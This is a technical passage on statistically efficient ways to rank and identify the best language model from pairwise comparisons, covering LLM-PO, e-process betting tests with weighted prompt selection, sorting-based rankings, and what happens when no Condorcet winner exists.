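LLM-PO also has a version without scores, which assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. Its rule is the same as the cheapest-opponent rule with equal prices. Hu and colleagues tested it 200 times at δ = 0.05 on 16 policies, which form 120 pairs. They generated the votes from evenly spaced scores, so the best policy beat the runner-up only about 53% of the time. In this setting, any δ-correct procedure needs at least about 2,100 comparisons.

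Three simpler designs had not stopped after 30,000 comparisons. One tested all pairs in turn, one chose pairs at random, and one usually compared the current leader with its strongest opponent. LLM-PO stopped well before that limit and earlier than two adapted bandit methods. The stopping threshold it used in this test has no proven error guarantee, although its choices were right more than 95% of the time.

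In tests with six policies for Llama-3 8B, LLM-PO also matched or beat the other methods on all four simple tasks, which included adding numbers and unscrambling words. These tests had a limit of 60 or 90 comparisons, so they measured accuracy for a fixed budget.

A Bradley–Terry model can't represent a cycle, because its scores put all the arms in a single order. If every pair meets equally often, the fitted scores rank the arms by their total number of wins. In the earlier example with four models, the fitted scores would therefore place Y above W even though W beats every other model, and more votes would not correct this.

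### Choosing the prompts as well

Some prompts reveal more than others about which of two models is better. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses both which models to compare and which prompts to use. For each pair of models, the method runs two *e-processes*, running measures of evidence that work like the gambler's money in earlier sections. Each model has its own gambler, who starts with $1 and bets on that model, and the model whose gambler first reaches $20 is declared better. The chance of declaring the worse model better is at most 5%.

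After each vote, the gamblers' money is multiplied by

(p(x)/q(x)) × (1 ± λ(y − ½)).

Here y is 1 or 0 depending on which model won, or ½ for a tie, which leaves the bet unchanged. The size of the bet is λ, and the plus sign is for the gambler who bets on the model that wins when y is 1. Prompt x makes up a share p(x) of the prompts the evaluator cares about, and the test chose it with probability q(x). The ratio p(x)/q(x) corrects for choosing some prompts more often than others, as inverse propensity weighting does for audits.

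Suppose two prompts matter equally, and the better model wins 90% of votes on the first and 60% on the second, or 75% overall. If these figures were known in advance, the best plan would be to use the first, more decisive prompt about 58% of the time. The formulas give about 21 votes to reach $20, compared with 23 if both prompts were used equally often.

The evaluator doesn't know these win rates, so Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a language model to predict them from the prompts and earlier votes. Poor predictions make the test slower but don't raise its error rate, because the correction holds for any selection method that gives every prompt some chance of being chosen. On three sets of stored votes, the method needed fewer votes than choosing prompts at random in 57% to 59% of trials, a modest gain.

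The tests picked the right model in about 92%, 86% and 97% of trials. The 86% figure came from a dataset with fewer than 100 votes for each pair. Even with a 60% win rate, a test needs about 150 votes to reach $20, so many of the tests on that dataset could not produce a decision.

A standard sorting algorithm decides which pairs to test when ranking many models. Merge sort, for example, needs at most 213 of the 1,035 possible comparisons to rank 46 models. The method also allows a higher error rate for pairs that are nearly tied or need many votes to separate, while keeping the total below a set limit. The table gives results for a version that uses quicksort, which needs about 230 comparisons on average for 46 models. Agreement is the share of votes that favor the higher-ranked model, and a random order would score 50%.

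| Dataset | Models | Share of votes used | Agreement | Agreement of a Bradley–Terry ranking from all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| PPE | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Finding the best model doesn't require a full ranking. A knockout tournament among 46 models has 45 matches, and the Condorcet winner plays at most six of them. If each match has an error rate of δ/6, the Condorcet winner wins the tournament with probability at least 1 − δ.

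### If there is no Condorcet winner

Most methods for dueling bandits, including *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026), assume that a Condorcet winner exists. The table shows what each design assumes and what happens in a cycle. The two versions of LLM-PO have separate rows.

| Design | Assumption | Result if there is no Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Gharat and colleagues | A Condorcet winner exists | May name a model that clearly loses to another |
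| Hu and colleagues, without scores | A Condorcet winner exists | Aims for the model with the least bad worst result, with no stated error rate |
| Hu and colleagues, with scores | Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model | Names the model with the highest fitted score |
| Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | Each prompt has a fixed win rate, and no pair is exactly tied overall | Each pair's result is still reliable, but the ranking can depend on the order of the comparisons |

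Suppose X beats Y 80% of the time, Y beats Z 80% of the time, and Z beats X 55% of the time. If each pair meets equally often, the evidence against Y and Z builds up about 38 times as fast as the evidence against X. DCTAS's rule would then stop and name X, although Z beats it. In a knockout between the three, the model that skips the opening match wins. For example, if X and Y play first, X wins and then loses to Z.

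An evaluator can guard against this by testing the apparent winner against every other model, including those already dropped. If every model has clearly lost to at least one other, the evaluator can report that there is no Condorcet winner. With four models and the $60 gambler test, the chance of wrongly reporting this is at most 5%.

The evaluator then needs another definition of the best model, preferably one chosen before the votes come in. The Borda winner, the model with the highest average win rate against the others, always exists, apart from ties, and ordinary best-arm methods can find it. Each time a procedure samples a model, the model meets a randomly chosen opponent and scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so its true mean is its average win rate. This is slower when a Condorcet winner does exist. In the running example, A's average win rate is 2.7 percentage points above B's,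 and telling them apart this way takes at least 7,450 duels, compared with 3,310 when A and B meet directly.
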